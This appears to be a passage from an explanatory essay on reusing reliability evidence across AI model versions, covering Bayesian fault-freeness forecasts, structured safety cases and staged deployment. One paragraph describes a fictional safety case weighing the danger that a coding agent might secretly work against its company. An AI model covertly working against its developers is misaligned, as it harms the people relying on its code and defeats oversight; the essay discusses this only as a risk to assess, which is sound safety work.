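Statisticians have looked for ways to keep some of the old evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes work on replacing an old system with a new one and on moving an existing system to a new environment. A model release often involves both. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for self-driving cars that carry over evidence from before a change if engineers can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. Other methods combine the old evidence with engineers' confidence that the software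 has no faults.

### Why a record needs a reason behind it

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) shows how such confidence enters a forecast. Let *p* be the probability that the software has no fault of a certain kind, and *q* the chance that faulty software fails on any one request. The chance of *m* requests without a failure is

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*m*

As *m* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and leaves only *p*. Successful tests raise *p*, but hardly at all if the fault is so rare that the tests would probably miss it.

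Suppose a fault would cause one failure per 100 million requests, and engineers are 70 percent confident that a system doesn't have it. Passing a million tests raises their confidence only to about 70.2 percent. The chance that the system handles the next billion requests without a failure is also about 70.2 percent, because the fault would almost certainly cause a failure within that many requests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case forecasts of this kind.

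An observer who knew nothing else about the system would estimate, from the same million tests, only a 0.1 percent chance that it would handle a billion requests without a failure. Almost all the difference comes from the engineers' reason for starting at 70 percent.

Nobody could defend that figure for a language model's misbehavior in general, because models misbehave at measurable rates. The figure makes sense only for a specific failure, such as helping to build a particular weapon, and even then research on models' internals can't yet justify it.

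### Safety cases and a working rule

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a template for using seven kinds of evidence, including test results, data from the field, comparisons and mechanistic evidence. A developer can therefore combine a model's past record with knowledge of its internal workings, but must still decide how much weight to give each.

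*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety case for a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. It considers the danger that the agent might secretly work against the company. Assessing that danger requires asking three questions that a clean record would not answer: how quickly people could respond after detecting a problem, whether the agent would become more capable during the period the case covers, and what to do about code already in shipped products.

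Barrett and colleagues also want whoever approves the system to show that they understand the argument, for example by predicting what the system will do and challenging the evidence. They have designed tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them.

The engineering rules suggest a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. A developer should rely fully on a behavioral record only for the same version of a model, with the same tools and similar uses. After a change, they should explain why parts of the old record still apply, then test that explanation on the new model. Even if a model's internals can't certify safety, *EvalSafetyGap* notes that findings about them can suggest ways to test whether a safeguard still works in a new version.

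If the developer can't justify carrying over the old record, the new model needs a record of its own. One method for self-driving cars is to limit their use at first and expand it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. Crawley and Tanaka propose doing the same for groups of AI agents, re-estimating the critical size for each generation of models. Expanding in stages is safe only if people can recover from the failures along the way.
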